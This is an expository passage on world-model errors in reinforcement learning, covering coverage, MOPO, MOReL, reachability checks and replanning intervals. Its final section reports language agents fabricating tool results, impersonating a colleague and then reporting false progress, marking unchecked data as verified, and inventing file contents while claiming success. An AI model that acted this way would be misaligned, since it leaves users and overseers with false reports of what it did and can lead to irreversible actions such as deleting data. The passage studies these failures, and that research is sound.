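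Variance across random noise has another weakness. All the samples come from one set of weights, so if the model has learned a false rule, every sample may follow it. And where an outcome is random, even a perfect model's samples should differ.

### Is missing data the cause?

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is mainly a coverage problem, occurring where the model has seen too few combinations of states and actions. Their best evidence comes from continuing training with every task sampled equally often. Previously, the 20 tasks with the most frames had made up 26% of the training data and the bottom 20 only 0.7%. Equal sampling raised rollout quality by 0.88 decibels and made the model more sensitive to actions. Extra training of the compression step with the original sampling lowered image accuracy by 0.01 decibels, while training both parts of the model with equal sampling raised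 it by 0.44, so longer training alone does not explain that gain.

The compression step also failed badly on the ten unseen tasks, where its image accuracy was about 17 decibels, compared with 39 on familiar tasks. A public compressor trained on far more varied data reached almost 37 decibels on the same unseen tasks. This fits the coverage explanation, but the two compressors also differ in design.

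The table's direct measures of coverage fit this explanation less well. Distance to the nearest training examples predicts divergence worse than the three signals do, and the number of training frames is barely better than guessing. A frame count is a crude measure, since a thousand frames of a motionless robot cover very little. But poor coverage cannot be the only cause, because more data would not fix a model that averages two outcomes.

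Hansen and Wang next used the round-trip signal to choose new data. The agent imagined candidate action sequences 32 steps long, picked the one with the highest signal and carried out 16 steps of it in the real simulator before choosing again. They collected 50 trajectories for each unseen task in this way, fine-tuned the model on them and used it for planning. They did the same with other sources of data:

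| New data for the unseen tasks | Rollout quality (decibels) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Chosen by the round-trip signal | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Person playing freely | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Random actions alone score 0.118. The targeted data raised the model's score from 76% to about 90% of what expert data achieved. That is 57% of the gain from expert data, and it required no expert.

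Random actions made the rollouts far more accurate but lowered the task score from 0.276 to 0.228. Hansen and Wang point out that a planner only needs accuracy around the behaviour that solves the task, which random actions rarely reach. The scores are also noisy, since each averages three episodes on each of ten tasks. On ten familiar tasks, recordings of an agent doing nothing appeared to help more than all the sources combined (0.316 against 0.308), which is hard to explain except by chance.

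All these results come from one fairly small model and simulated tasks. Hansen and Wang leave open whether they hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robots with noisy sensors.

### Charging for uncertainty

An agent that cannot collect more data can make uncertain plans less attractive. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from each predicted reward,

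r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where λ sets the price of uncertainty. They then train the policy in the model as usual.

Suppose a robot can reach the next room in six steps by a familiar side corridor or in three through an unfamiliar door. The only reward is 1 on arrival, so with γ = 0.9 the model predicts returns of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and 0.9² = 0.81. Let u be 0.01 for every familiar step and 0.4 for pushing the unfamiliar door, which is the second of the three steps. Discounting uncertainty in the same way as reward gives:

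| | Side corridor | Unfamiliar door |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Discounted uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Penalised return with λ = 1 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The penalty reverses the choice. At λ ≈ 0.66 the two plans tie, and below that the robot heads for the door.

If the door is unlocked, the robot gets 0.22 less reward on every trip with the penalty than without it. If the door is locked, trying it would end the trip with no reward, so the robot gets 0.59 more with the penalty. On a single trip, the penalty is worth using if the chance that the door opens is below 0.59/0.81, or about 73%. The robot can't determine that chance from u, which only measures how unsure the model is.

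Yu and colleagues prove that no policy's penalised return can exceed its real return if λ is large enough and u is ideal, meaning that it never underestimates the model's error, measured as total variation distance. With rewards between 0 and r_max, an error at one step can inflate the predicted return by at most the size of the error times the highest possible value, r_max/(1 − γ), discounted by one step. Setting λ to γr_max/(1 − γ) makes the penalty λu at least this large at every step.

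Let J be the real return, J̃ the penalised return, U(π) the discounted uncertainty along policy π's rollouts, and π̂ the policy with the highest J̃. For any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π).

The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate π's return by as much as λU(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. The agent therefore does nearly as well as any good policy that stays in familiar states. If the best policy passes through unfamiliar states, the guarantee is much weaker.

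With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the theory sets λ to 99. If a model gives a door a 94% chance of opening when the true figure is 95%, the penalty for that step is 0.99, almost as much as the largest possible reward. The reviewers also mentioned that the bound is loose, according to NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020). In practice, Yu and colleagues treat λ as a setting the user tunes.

Their practical u also departs from the theory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says MOPO-style methods typically measure uncertainty by ensemble disagreement, but the original MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. This penalises randomness, such as a handle that sometimes sticks, even when the networks have learned to predict it accurately. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that Yu and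 colleagues tried only this noise-based estimate and that later work used ensemble-based estimates in MOPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) penalises epistemic uncertainty when training policies for real robots from recordings.

MOPO scored higher on 11 of 12 standard datasets than the same kind of agent without the penalty. It could also still learn new behaviour. From recordings of a simulated two-legged robot running, MOPO learned to jump while running. Its return was about 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 2,971 for the unpenalised agent.

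The exception was a hopping robot with recordings that included expert behaviour. MOPO scored 23.7 there, compared with 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for a policy that copied the recorded actions. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance even when the data contain it. Poor results like these are one argument for dropping the penalty, as Ni and colleagues did in NEUBAY.

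### Ending the episode

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard threshold instead. It trains four networks and computes the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds the threshold, the imagined agent moves to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ at every step. The method mainly adds the computation for the ensemble and the work of tuning the threshold.

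In the example, a threshold of 0.3 would send the robot to HALT as soon as it pushed the unfamiliar door. A reward of 100 in the next room would make no difference, because the imagined robot could never reach it. Under MOPO, a large enough reward outweighs the penalty, and Yu and colleagues point out that a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

Kidambi and colleagues also show when the line is expensive. Let T be the step at which the best policy first enters unknown territory. With rewards between −R and R, plentiful data and a good planner, the agent can lose up to

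(2R/(1 − γ)) · E[γᵀ]

compared with that policy. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, returns range from −100 to 100. If the best policy enters unknown territory at step 300, the loss is at most about 10. If it does so at step 10, the bound is about 181, which is hardly a guarantee at all. Some of that territory may be unknown only by definition. Kidambi and colleagues class a state as unknown whenever they cannot guarantee the model's accuracy there, even if its predictions happen to be right.

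MOReL averaged 64.4 on the 12 datasets, against 36.6 for MOPO, and scored 108.7 on the hopping robot's expert recordings. MOPO did better on all four datasets for the running robot. The methods also differ in how they measure uncertainty and train the policy, so these scores don't show whether a hard stop is better than a penalty. The hard stop did limit exploitation. The predicted return never rose far above the real one when it was used, and several policies trained without it got worse after a few hundred updates.

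The reward assigned after a rollout is stopped matters as well as the stop itself. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout when it reaches unfamiliar states and assigns a reward of 0 from then on. This discourages an agent that would otherwise have earned positive rewards. But if the designer sets a reward of −1 for every step, receiving 0 forever is the best available outcome, so the agent has a reason to seek out unfamiliar states.

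### Rejecting states the agent cannot reach

Penalties and stops based on disagreement between networks miss an error that all the networks share. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a separate network, called an evaluator, to estimate whether the agent can reach each target it plans with. These targets may be predicted next states or more distant subgoals.

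Some targets are impossible anywhere, such as a robot halfway through a shut door. Others are possible states that the agent can't reach from where it is now. In Zhao and colleagues' test game, an agent crosses a grid with lava traps to collect a sword and a shield and then fight a monster. It can never put the sword down, so after picking it up, the agent can't reach any state without it.

The evaluator learns D(s, g), the number of steps the agent needs to get from state s to target g, with the update

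D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where s′ is the state that really came next. D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ matches the target and infinite if the episode ended somewhere else. For an unreachable target no real step ever supplies the 0, so the estimate keeps growing. The evaluator outputs a probability for each number of steps up to 15 and puts everything longer into a final category. A Dyna agent needs only the probability of arriving in one step. If that is close to zero, it skips the update and so keeps a hallucinated value from spreading.

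The choice of training targets matters because an evaluator that learns only from targets the agent reached has no examples of unreachable ones and may approve every target. Zhao and colleagues therefore take half the targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task and a quarter from the agent's own generator. Even if all five networks in an ensemble predict that a locked door will open, the evaluator can still learn that the robot never reaches the other side, provided its training data includes real pushes on that door or experience similar enough to generalise from.

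One agent's generator produced impossible targets about 3% of the time and possible but unreachable ones about 5% of the time. With an evaluator, the agent based its plans on such targets less often and did better on grids it had not trained on. A Dyna agent also improved when it skipped updates that an evaluator rejected.

The evaluator adds one pass for each target and requires extra targets for training. If it rejects every candidate, the agent has to generate more or explore. The evaluator can also reject good targets because D depends on the current policy. If a robot hasn't yet learned to turn handles, the evaluator will treat everything behind a door as unreachable. Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent that wrongly rules out a reachable target may turn to a riskier one.

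### Repairing the model from comparisons

Caution leaves the faulty prediction in place. In RENEW, Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to correct it by showing someone two imagined transitions and asking which is more realistic. For transitions σ⁰ and σ¹, the model's probability of the answer "σ⁰" is

P(σ⁰ ≻ σ¹) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ¹) − ℓ(σ⁰))),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the world model gives to the transition. Suppose the model gives a robot a 0.8 probability of passing through a locked door and 0.2 of staying outside. The formula gives 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2 for the correct answer, "staying outside is more realistic". Training raises this number, which means moving probability from the false outcome to the true one.

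Comparisons carry little information, so RENEW mostly collects them for states where an ensemble's predictions disagree. It fine-tunes the model on these comparisons, measures the disagreement again and repeats. With 1,600 comparisons, accuracy on 10 × 10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons were spread evenly. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, evenly spread comparisons made the model worse, while RENEW improved it.

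Learning a model from nothing takes much more data. Bhamidipaty and colleagues used a million answers to match or beat the accuracy that 1,000 real transitions provided. A designer who can collect real transitions safely should usually do that instead.

The answers in these experiments came from a program that had access to the true rules, and the environments were mostly small grids. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and uncertainty but did not test whether a planner stopped exploiting the repaired model. The method picks questions on which the networks disagree, so it may never test a mistake they all share. Human judges could introduce new errors. Someone who has only seen hinged doors might reject a correct prediction that a door slides into the ceiling, and the repaired model would then omit a route that exists.

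### Collecting data where the model is weak

An agent that can still act in its environment may be able to replace the model's guess with an observation. It adds uncertainty to the reward as a bonus, r + wu, instead of subtracting it, and so goes where the networks disagree. The bonus shrinks as data arrive and the networks' predictions converge.

Liu and colleagues use one uncertainty signal both to reward the agent for exploring and to discard imagined rollouts that look unreliable. The agent flags a step if the step's uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the average for that depth of rollout, and drops the rollout if at least a quarter of its steps are flagged. After 100,000 training steps in the driving simulator, the agent drove 502 metres per episode, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. Exploring and filtering each helped on its own. But the agent's crashes were more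 severe, with an average intensity of 3,064 against DreamerV3's 2,449.

An agent that is cautious while collecting data can stay uncertain about the states it avoids, because it records nothing there. In *Beyond Conservatism*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use separate policies for caution and exploration in agents that learn to imitate an expert. The main policy is penalised for uncertainty, while a second policy, the explorer, gets a bonus for it, multiplied by an estimate of whether the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour from the state the explorer has reached. The explorer controls 150 of the 500 steps in a training episode and is not used after training.

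They compared this with an earlier method that has the same cautious objective but no explorer. Success rates rose from 41.3% to 100% in a maze and from 30% to 70% in closing a tap, but fell slightly, from 75% to 70%, in pressing a handle. Each result averages only three training runs. When the explorer sought uncertainty without considering whether the agent could recover, later performance dropped, most clearly in the maze and in a walking task. This agrees with Hansen and Wang's finding that some data make a model more accurate without making it more useful. The explorer adds parameters and computation, and its estimate of whether the agent can recover comes from the same imperfect model.

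For the robot with two routes, the price of staying cautious depends on how often it makes the trip. Let p be the chance that the unfamiliar door is unlocked, and suppose that it stays that way. Trying it once costs 0.59 if it is locked, and gains 0.22 on this trip and every later one if it opens. Over N trips the expected gain is

0.22pN − 0.59(1 − p).

With p = 0.5, trying the door is worthwhile if the robot will make at least three trips, and with p = 0.1, if it will make at least 25. Under a penalty with λ = 1, the robot would take the side corridor on every trip, however many it made. If trying the door could destroy the robot, it would also lose the value of all later trips if the trial failed. With p = 0.5, it should then never try the door, because a trial would be equally likely to lose 0.59 or gain 0.22 on each later trip.

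## Choosing how often to observe again while acting

An agent that imagines 32 steps ahead can carry out one, 16, or all 32 of the planned actions before it observes the world again. The replanning interval is therefore a separate choice from the rollout horizon. A longer interval requires fewer observations and less computation, but the agent acts for longer on uncorrected predictions.

Designers choose very different intervals. *Dream-MPC* predicts three steps ahead and carries out one. Of the ten robot policies that *Grounded World Model* (2026) compares, six carry out 20 actions between observations (about a second of movement), three carry out 40 and one 16.

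### A square-root rule

Suppose that an observation removes all error and that every step without one adds q to the expected squared error. The first action after an observation then has an error of 0, the second an error of q, and the last of K actions an error of (K − 1)q. The average is q(K − 1)/2. If each observation costs c, in the same units, the average cost per step is

c/K + q(K − 1)/2.

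The first term falls as K grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where its slope, −c/K² + q/2, is zero, so the best interval is

K = √(2c/q).

With c = 8 and q = 0.25, the best interval is 8, which gives an average penalty of 1.875 per step. Intervals of 4 and 16 both give 2.375, about a quarter more. Because the best interval grows with the square root of c, overestimating c by a factor of four only doubles the interval.

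A designer can read q off the plot of model error against rollout length recommended in "Choosing how far ahead to imagine". Setting c is harder, because the designer must judge how much error one observation is worth.

### When the assumptions change

The rule assumes that errors add up. In many environments they multiply or fade instead. With the factor L from the earlier section, each step multiplies the existing squared error by L² before adding q. The average costs, again with c = 8 and q = 0.25, are then:

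| Replanning interval | Errors fade (L = 0.9) | Errors add (L = 1) | Errors multiply (L = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 2.38 | 2.43 |
| 6 | 1.82 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| 8 | 1.61 | 1.88 | 2.36 |
| 16 | 1.40 | 2.38 | 6.44 |
| 32 | 1.35 | 4.13 | 77.9 |

When errors multiply, the best interval drops to 6, and looking too late does far more harm than looking too early. When they fade, the squared error never exceeds 1.32, and the agent does best by never looking again, as long as nothing happens that the model leaves out. In *AdaReP*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result for planners in general. In their bound, the penalty for following an old plan for m steps can grow exponentially with m.

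Real sensors also leave some error behind. Suppose that errors add and each reading has a squared error of 4. If the agent replaces its prediction with the reading, every step carries an extra error of 4, and the best interval is still 8. The agent does better to average the two, giving more weight to the more accurate one. A prediction with squared error p and a reading with independent squared error r combine into an estimate with squared error

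pr/(p + r).

When the agent takes a reading every 8 steps, the prediction's squared error settles at 4 just before each reading. Averaging the prediction with the reading reduces the squared error to 2, and the next 8 steps add 2 again. The loss per step is 3.875, compared with 5.875 when the reading replaces the prediction. An interval of 6 steps is slightly better, with a loss of 3.77 per step.

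Finally, the rule treats every error as one the agent can make up for later. An irreversible action needs a separate test. Let p be the chance that the agent has the state wrong and that acting on it would cause a loss D. If a look would reveal the mistake, it is worthwhile whenever

pD > c.

With c = 8 and D = 1,000, the robot should look whenever p is above 0.8%, even if it looked one step ago.

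### When observations are expensive

For a robot with a camera, c is mostly the time it takes to plan again, since taking the picture adds almost nothing. In other settings, c comes mainly from the measurement. *To Measure or Not* (2025) considers crop management, where each measurement takes a farmer money, time and effort. Nam, Fleming and Brunskill had already formalised the choice of whether to measure in 2021, with an agent that can accept an explicit penalty to see the complete state. *To Measure or Not* argues for giving each measurement its own penalty because, for example, a heart-rate reading is much cheaper than a glucose test.

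Observing can also change what the agent observes. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chooses both an action and whether to measure the hidden state at each step, where measuring may do harm later. They test this on a health app that decides when to send users an intervention and when to survey them. A survey shows how the user is doing, but too many might lead the user to ignore the app. Gao and colleagues prove that measuring can speed up learning and raise the value of the best policy despite this harm.

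Sometimes the agent controls its observations only through its choice of action. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) gives each action a its own probability β(a) of revealing the state that follows. Such irregular observations are less useful than the same number of regular ones. If every action has a β of 1/8, the agent observes once every eight steps on average, but when it acts, its last observation is on average seven steps old. If it observes exactly every eight steps, the average age is 3.5 steps. In the additive example, the average squared error is therefore 1.75 with irregular observations and 0.875 with regular ones.

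### Four triggers

An agent doesn't need to fix its interval in advance. The four triggers below all fit into the same loop:

1. Observe, plan, and store the planned actions with the states they should lead to.
2. Before each action, check the trigger. If it fires, or the plan has run out, return to step 1.
3. Otherwise carry out the action and return to step 2.

With a **fixed interval**, the agent observes again after every K actions. This needs no signal from the model, so the agent still observes on schedule when the model is badly calibrated. However, the schedule doesn't adjust to events. If somebody closes the door just after the robot looks, the robot won't notice until the interval ends. The best K can also change within one task. Cheng and colleagues found that a robot arm opening a door could follow an old plan for longer when it was far from the hinge than when it was near it,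 where a small hand movement turns the door a long way.

A trigger based on **rising uncertainty** adds up the model's uncertainty over each step since the last observation and fires when the total passes a limit. The agent can compute this total without a new observation, so the trigger suits tasks where observations take a lot of time or resources. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) used a related rule that switches to the next-best plan when uncertainty within a sequence of actions becomes high. On an unfamiliar drawer-packing task, the success rate rose from 67.5% to 74.0%, but the designers had to set the threshold by hand for that task.

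This trigger misses errors the model is confident about. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a driving agent whose imagined states gradually lost information about obstacles. A classifier that detected obstacles from these states scored 0.85 at the start and 0.71 after 15 imagined steps, where 0.5 is guessing. Disagreement among the models in the agent's ensemble scored 0.52 as a sign of obstacles, so it gave no warning.

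The third trigger fires on a **mismatch between prediction and observation**. After each action, the agent compares the observed state z with the stored prediction ẑ and replans if

‖z − ẑ‖ > ε.

Cheng and colleagues' AdaReP makes the tolerance ε smaller when recent mismatches have been large or when small actions have been producing large changes. On a real robot arm, it made over 80% fewer queries to the world model than replanning at every step, and succeeded in 36 of 50 trials compared with 34. Fifty trials are too few to tell the two success rates apart, so the gain is in computation. Across 30 simulated control tasks, it cut queries by 54.5% with nearly the same average score.

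This trigger reduces planning but not observation, because the agent has to observe after every action. It also detects a mistake only after the agent has made it. Blurred or noisy images can also look like a mismatch. When Cheng and colleagues corrupted the camera images, AdaReP replanned unnecessarily even though its predictions were accurate, and it lost much of its advantage.

To catch an **imminent irreversible action**, the agent estimates p and D before each planned action and observes first if pD > c. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that continue learning in the real world. Its world model learns from demonstrations of both failures and successes, and predicts whether the next few steps will lead to a failure that needs human help. If so, a separate recovery policy can take over. The model is most likely to miss kinds of failure that the demonstrations do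 not contain. The agent also estimates p from its predicted state, so if it wrongly believes that a glass is empty, it may see no danger in tipping it over.

These triggers work well together. A fixed interval can set the longest time between observations, and the other triggers can shorten it. A monitor also lets an agent save computation by planning only when something goes wrong. In *Back on Track* (2026), a robot normally follows a trained policy, and a monitor starts corrective planning with a world model. A planning cycle adds 108 milliseconds to the policy's 180, but only when the monitor triggers it. Planning left time for 20% fewer control steps within the 30-second limit, but the robot succeeded more often.

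### What happens when only the interval changes

*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) reports that planning at every step performed about 20% better on average than planning every five steps. In most of its experiments, however, planning every five steps performed only slightly worse and saved a lot of planning time.

Replanning can also make up for a planner that chooses badly. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) carried out the action sequences that two planners had considered. In the PointMaze maze task, planning succeeded in 91% of episodes, although the top-scoring sequence at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. According to Zhang and Li, a wider search and replanning from new observations both helped.

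Dream-MPC makes an interval of 1 practical by reducing the computation needed for each decision. Its trained policy proposes five sequences of three actions, and the planner improves each with a single step in the direction that raises predicted return. This takes 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 evaluations of the world model per decision, compared with 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 for the usual search. Each new plan also starts partly from the previous one.

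With the strongest base agent, Dream-MPC raised the average score over 24 tasks by 20.5% compared with that agent's own search. With a weaker policy, it did worse than the usual search, scoring 433 against 657 on one group of tasks. Dream-MPC also reduced decision time much less than it reduced the number of evaluations, because a graphics processor can run many rollouts at once. In one task, a decision took 18.2 milliseconds instead of 18.8.

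### Why robots can dither when they look too often

Many robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, or chunk, directly from camera images and carry out part of it before looking again. They often have no separate world model, but their designers still have to choose the interval between observations. Very short intervals can make these robots perform worse, even though the square-root rule would suggest them because camera images are easy to get. *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies* (2026) notes that running a large policy at every step adds delay and makes the motors chatter, while carrying out whole chunks lets errors compound.

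The same pattern appears in simulations that pause while the policy computes, so delay cannot be the whole explanation. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, trace the pattern to missing memory. A person demonstrating a task remembers how long they have paused or which way they decided to go, but a policy that sees only the last two camera frames lacks this information. Each time it observes, it may pick a different action that some demonstrator would have taken in that position. Their robots hovered over a table leg and kept lining it up without ever inserting it, or switched between two ways of pushing a block until time ran out. A longer interval between observations keeps the robot on one choice long enough to make progress.

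To test this, Zeng and colleagues kept the predicted chunk at 15 actions and varied the interval from 1 to 15. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best at intermediate intervals in all four simulated tasks. When the demonstrations came from a programmed expert whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, the best interval was 1. In a furniture-assembly task, adding hidden plans and pauses to the programmed expert made intermediate intervals best again.

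Giving the policy more memory also removed the need for long intervals. Two tasks on real two-armed robots show the change:

| Task | Camera frames in memory | Interval of 2 | Interval of 4 | Interval of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip out a single pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Tip out a single pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Slide paper into a small bag | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Slide paper into a small bag | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |

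Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the true success rate could easily differ by 20 percentage points. But the best interval fell from 8 to 2 in both tasks, and it also became shorter in the simulations. Extending the memory to 12 frames lowered the success rate at an interval of 2 to 75% in both tasks, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the extra data that longer histories require. Scarce data alone can also favour a longer interval. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the programmed expert did best at an interval of 4.

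Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, tested a policy that picks moving cubes off a conveyor belt. An early version did best with an interval of 5 and a later version with 15. The later version barely moved during the first few actions of each chunk, so if it observed again too soon, it saw almost the same scene, predicted the same slow start and made little progress. An adaptive rule that ended a chunk early when the policy was uncertain never beat the best fixed interval. The policy was uncertain when several actions were equally good, even though observing again made no difference then, and it could be confident just as the cube was about to move away.

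What the robot does while it computes matters as much. At an interval of 10, methods that stopped the robot to compute each new chunk succeeded in 20% of trials, while those that computed it during the current movement succeeded in 60–75%. Methods that joined one chunk smoothly to the next did better than those that only reduced the delay, because a robot loses time when a new chunk starts far from where the old one ended. For the early version, changing the interval to 5 gave 71% success with no training, slightly more than the 64–69% from extra reinforcement learning. These are small studies of one policy, with 15 to 20 real trials per setting.

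The interval used in training can matter too. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), agents that learned from fixed recordings did about equally well overall whether they replanned after every action or carried out whole chunks. Agents that had collected their own experience in whole chunks did much worse when tested with replanning after every action. A designer should therefore test the interval and the policy together. An agent can also learn the interval. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to train a small added network that decides how much of each chunk to carry out.

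### Plans that are always about to arrive

A planner with plenty of memory can still fail if it judges plans only by where they end. Suppose a robot plans five moves, scores each plan by how far the robot would be from the goal after the fifth, and makes one move before planning again. Each new plan ends one move later than the last, so the robot can keep postponing its arrival without getting a worse score.

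Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, call this horizon-reset procrastination. Their planner imagines five blocks of five actions each. For a goal one block away, they compare two plans with these predicted distances after each block:

| Plan | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts off arrival | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Arrives and stays | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

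The two plans are equal if they are scored only at block 5. An agent that carries out the whole plan reaches the goal with either one, but an agent that replans after the first block ends up six times further from the goal if it picks the first plan than if it picks the second.

Giving the agent more time did not help. Bansal and colleagues fitted its progress from one replan to the next with

Dₙ₊₁ = 0.579Dₙ + 0.041,

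where Dₙ is the distance from the goal after n replans. This settles at 0.041/(1 − 0.579) ≈ 0.097, apparently too far away to count as success. They then retrained the planner to reach each goal at the step where it occurred in the recorded data, and to stay there. The distance now settled at about 0.039. Success rates on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, changed accordingly:

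| Planner | Replans after 1 block | Replans after 5 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Search, scored at the last block | 34% | 90% |
| Trained planner, scored at the last block | 52% | 88% |
| Trained planner, scored at the goal's own step | 94% | 88% |

Each figure comes from 50 episodes, and Bansal and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from differences below about eight points. The differences in the first two rows are much larger. Someone who tested those planners only with frequent replanning might blame the world model, although planning with the same model succeeds 90% of the time when the interval is longer.

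Vesessook and Yang reached a similar conclusion in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026). When an agent carries out only the first K of H planned steps, a score at step H measures a state that the agent never directly reaches with that plan. Scoring at step K instead restored performance on Push-T and on TwoRoom, a navigation task with a doorway between two rooms. Adding up the scores along the whole plan helped across a wider set of standard tasks.

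Correct timing was not enough on a harder version of TwoRoom with a distant door. The best method that reduced each plan to a single score in the model's compressed state space succeeded in 26.5% of trials. Methods that used a local controller to reach intermediate waypoints succeeded in 78.8–92.7%. This gap reflects a different way of using the model to choose actions, not the effect of scoring earlier. A simple method that retrieved the nearest recorded example also did well, so much of the benefit may not require elaborate planning.

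A single distance to the goal is a poor guide when the agent has to move away from the goal to get through a door. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) also attributes a similar failure in TwoRoom to the planning objective. The agent reached 94.0% of goals 25 steps away but only 26.0% of those 100 steps away. Of three versions of its world model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions did best on the distant goals. More frequent observations would correct such an agent's estimate of its position, but it would still head toward the wall instead of the door.

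## How language agents come to treat predictions as facts

Frequent observation protects an agent only if the agent uses what it observes. A language-model agent usually receives the result of each command right after issuing it, which amounts to a replanning interval of 1, but it can still act for hours on a result it only expected. Its predictions and observations stay in the same text, and during routine record-keeping it can record a prediction as if it were an observation.

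### From a guess to a record

Suppose a company asks an agent to copy 12,000 customer records to a new server and then delete the originals. Before running the copy command, the agent writes that it will transfer all 12,000 records. The command returns a 300-line log that includes a warning near the end that the disk filled up after 8,400 records, but the last line is "finished". The agent takes that as confirmation and adds "12,000 records copied" to its notes. When the conversation becomes too long for the context window, the software has the model summarize it, and the summary includes the note but not the log. An hour later, the agent checks its notes, reads that the copy is complete, and deletes the originals.

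A reader can tell the prediction from the log while both are in the context, because the software marks where the model's text ends and a tool's output begins. The marks don't help if the model writes a tool's result itself. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects user reports of a coding agent doing this, for example after part of a batch of commands was cancelled or seemed to return nothing. A program that logs every command it runs could still reveal the fabrication, because the log would have no matching entry.

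The note "12,000 records copied" reads the same whether the agent found the number in the log or predicted it. The summary then leaves out the log, so nothing in the context contradicts the note. When the agent reopens its notes file, the tool accurately returns the sentence the agent wrote, and the sentence appears where observations normally do.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a more blatant version, in which an agent fails to download a file, makes up the contents, saves them as a file and reports success. When any later step opens that file, the tool that reads it works correctly but returns invented data.

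An agent can also mistake an observation for a guess. In *Reproducible post-tool confabulation in the 2026 World Cup widget*, a ChatGPT user reports that the model looked up real football results and a few turns later treated them as made up. This is one person's account, but it fits the same explanation. An agent that loses track of where a statement came from can dismiss an observation as easily as it can accept a guess.

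### Evidence that agents leave unused

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for Alex to reply. Two observations during the run showed what had gone wrong.

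Claude, a language model, read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in full and recorded the earliest fault that led to each failure. In 26% of runs, that fault was a fabrication, meaning that an agent asserted a fact, result or check it had never obtained. In another 11%, an agent misread or dropped an observation, and in 42%, it made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. The fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run.

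In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, asked to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, and never completely removed the false state. However, the sample contains only failed runs, so it excludes agents that noticed their mistake and recovered. The figures therefore describe how failures unfold and can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. They also come from a single automated annotator and vary widely between systems. Fabrication started 39% of the failures in one system and 7% in another.

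A false note is hard to catch partly because it triggers no error message. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in which agents try to survive in a simulated world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they lost track of details when no error prompted them.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent's earlier mistakes can also make new ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns common words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models did the first turn almost perfectly, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models tested, had made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

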